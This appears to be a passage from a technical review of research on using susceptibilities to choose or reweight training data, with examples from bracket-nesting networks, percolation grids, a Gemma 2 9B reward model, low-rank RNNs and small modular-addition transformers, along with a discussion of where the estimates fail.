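If the response matrix predicts how a change in data affects a network, a researcher can also use it to find a change that should produce a desired response. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) find the smallest such change. For example, if a measured quantity responds to two data sources at rates of 3 and 4, the smallest change that raises it by 1 increases the first by 0.12 and the second by 0.16, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Some responses can't be produced this way. If two heads respond identically to every available probe, no reweighting of the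 data can change one without changing the other.

They first tried to control the induction circuit in the three-million-parameter model. They took the tokens that were furthest toward the induction side of the second pattern and multiplied their weight in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Higher weights made them form sooner, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This is a fairly easy test, because a researcher who already knew about induction might have achieved something similar by selecting repeated phrases.

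Their second experiment was harder because two rules fitted the training data equally well. The task was to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Only the omitted strings distinguish the two rules, because a network that counts wrongly accepts them.

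When two solutions have equal loss, the theory favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient, by odds of roughly *n* raised to the power of the difference between the coefficients, where *n* is the number of training examples. A difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 100 to 1 when *n* is 10,000. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They found two kinds, generated more of each, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

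| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". Adding them to the training data made all 100 networks use the counting rule. As predicted, they raised the coefficient of the nesting rule and barely changed that of the counting rule. The "almost equal" strings have two brackets too many on one side. Adding these made nesting more common, as Wang and Murfet predicted, but not for the reason they gave. They expected the coefficient of the counting rule to rise, but both coefficients fell, and that of the nesting rule fell further.

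Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, also tested a prediction by retraining. Their network modelled grids in which a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. The susceptibility of the total loss mostly reflected how densely filled the training grids were. When they counted only the loss on squares that had to be filled for a path to exist, they predicted from the susceptibilities that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn. Networks retrained on data with more sparse grids did learn it faster. The part of the loss that researchers measure therefore affects what they can learn from a response.

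### A reward model with nine billion parameters

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a much larger model. A reward model scores the replies of a language model, and many reward models give higher scores to long or heavily formatted replies. The researchers reweighted 74,508 pairs of replies to reduce this bias in a model based on Gemma 2 9B. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test questions where the worse reply was longer or more formatted. It fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better reply was longer or more formatted, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

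The new weights also lowered accuracy by 44.1 percentage points on the easy cases among prompts that the model should answer instead of refusing. The method had sharply reduced the weight of 2,112 pairs in which the better reply was long and the worse one was a short refusal. When the researchers restored these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, so reducing those weights had caused most of it.

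The experiment measured losses on test questions, not the losses of particular heads. It therefore shows that susceptibilities can guide the choice of data in a large model, but not which internal structure changed. The researchers also used the same benchmark to define the target and obtain the main results. Accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 1.4 points, but they had consulted that one too when choosing the target.

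Weights computed for the 9B model worked about as well on Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, where accuracy on the hard questions rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points. The weights therefore seem to depend on both the data and the type of model.

### When the estimates can fail

A derivative is accurate only for small changes. In the one-weight example, a rate of 3 predicts a minimum at 0.3 when *h* is 0.1, and the actual minimum is at 0.25. When *h* is 0.5, the predicted minimum is at 1.5 and the actual one is at 0.75. The changes to the reward model's data were far outside the range where the approximation should hold, as the researchers acknowledge. They use the calculation as a guide to the direction of the change and tune its size by experiment.

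The sampler also has to explore the weights properly. If it covers only half the true spread in the one-weight example, the variance is a quarter of what it should be, and the estimated rate is 0.75 instead of 3. Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate depends on how strongly the researcher holds the weights near *w*\*. If that pull is as strong as the loss's, the variance halves and the rate becomes 1.5. An error that shrinks every head's response equally wouldn't affect comparisons between heads, but one that affects some heads more than others could create false groups. Baker and colleagues say the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet add that the standard guarantees of convergence probably don't apply to neural networks.

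Sampling near one trained network also gives no information about very different solutions, so Wang and Murfet needed examples of both networks that counted and networks that checked nesting before they could compare the two rules. Their method also depends on their hypothesis that ordinary training tends to find the solutions the probability distribution favours. The retraining experiments provide some of the evidence for it.

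### Learning as a perturbation

Training can also reveal differences between networks that behave identically. Suppose two networks each have two hidden units, and the second unit's input weight is 0 in both, so that unit stays at 0 for every input. An input of 1 then produces hidden activity of (1, 0) in both networks. The output weights are (1, 0) in the first network and (1, 3) in the second, but both networks output 1 because the second unit is inactive. Recording activity cannot distinguish the two networks, whatever the input.

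Suppose we train both networks for one step towards an output of 2, with a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent changes each unit's input weight in proportion to its output weight. The input weights become (1.1, 0) in the first network and (1.1, 0.3) in the second, and the first output weight rises to 1.1 in both. The outputs are now 1.21 and 2.11. Setting the second unit to 1 would also have exposed the hidden weight, but with training we don't need access to the units.

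In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) worked out this effect for linear recurrent networks whose weight matrix is built from a single pattern. Ten numbers describe how such a network learns. Four fully determine its output, and the other six affect only learning. Ger and Barak built two networks that shared the first four numbers but differed in some of the other six. The networks produced the same outputs, even with noise added to the input. But when both were trained on the same task, only one network's loss stalled for a while.

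They also describe the networks' hidden activity as identical, but only the two coordinates that summarise it were identical. The networks differed in the length of the vector that converts one of these coordinates into the activity of individual neurons, so recording every neuron could have distinguished them. The two-unit example doesn't have this problem, and recurrent networks that differed only in suitably chosen output weights wouldn't have it either.

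Interpreting a learning curve requires knowing the learning rule. In the two-unit example, the first network would also reach 2.11 after one step if its learning rate were about 0.45. Researchers can rule out this explanation in an artificial network because they set the rate themselves, but in a brain they don't know the rate or even the rule. Networks that share all ten numbers also learn identically even if their individual weights differ, so their learning curves can't distinguish them.

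Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, perturbed training itself. He briefly tripled the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, in small transformers learning to add numbers modulo 97. He then measured how the test loss had changed after 500 steps. He repeated this three times from each saved checkpoint with different random batches, and the responses were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.934 out of 1. Truong points out that work on susceptibilities has not made this comparison, because it measures responses by sampling around a network, not by continuing to train it.

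He then tried to predict the responses from 15 measurements of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, the measurements helped predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly. He also used them to pair checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike. The pairs matched 16.1% better than pairs chosen by loss and weight size alone, but 30% of control tests with shuffled measurements did at least as well. The measurements could therefore track a network's progress within its own training run, but they did not show that two networks had reached the same state. The study covers one small task and one kind of perturbation, and other measurements might still identify matching states.
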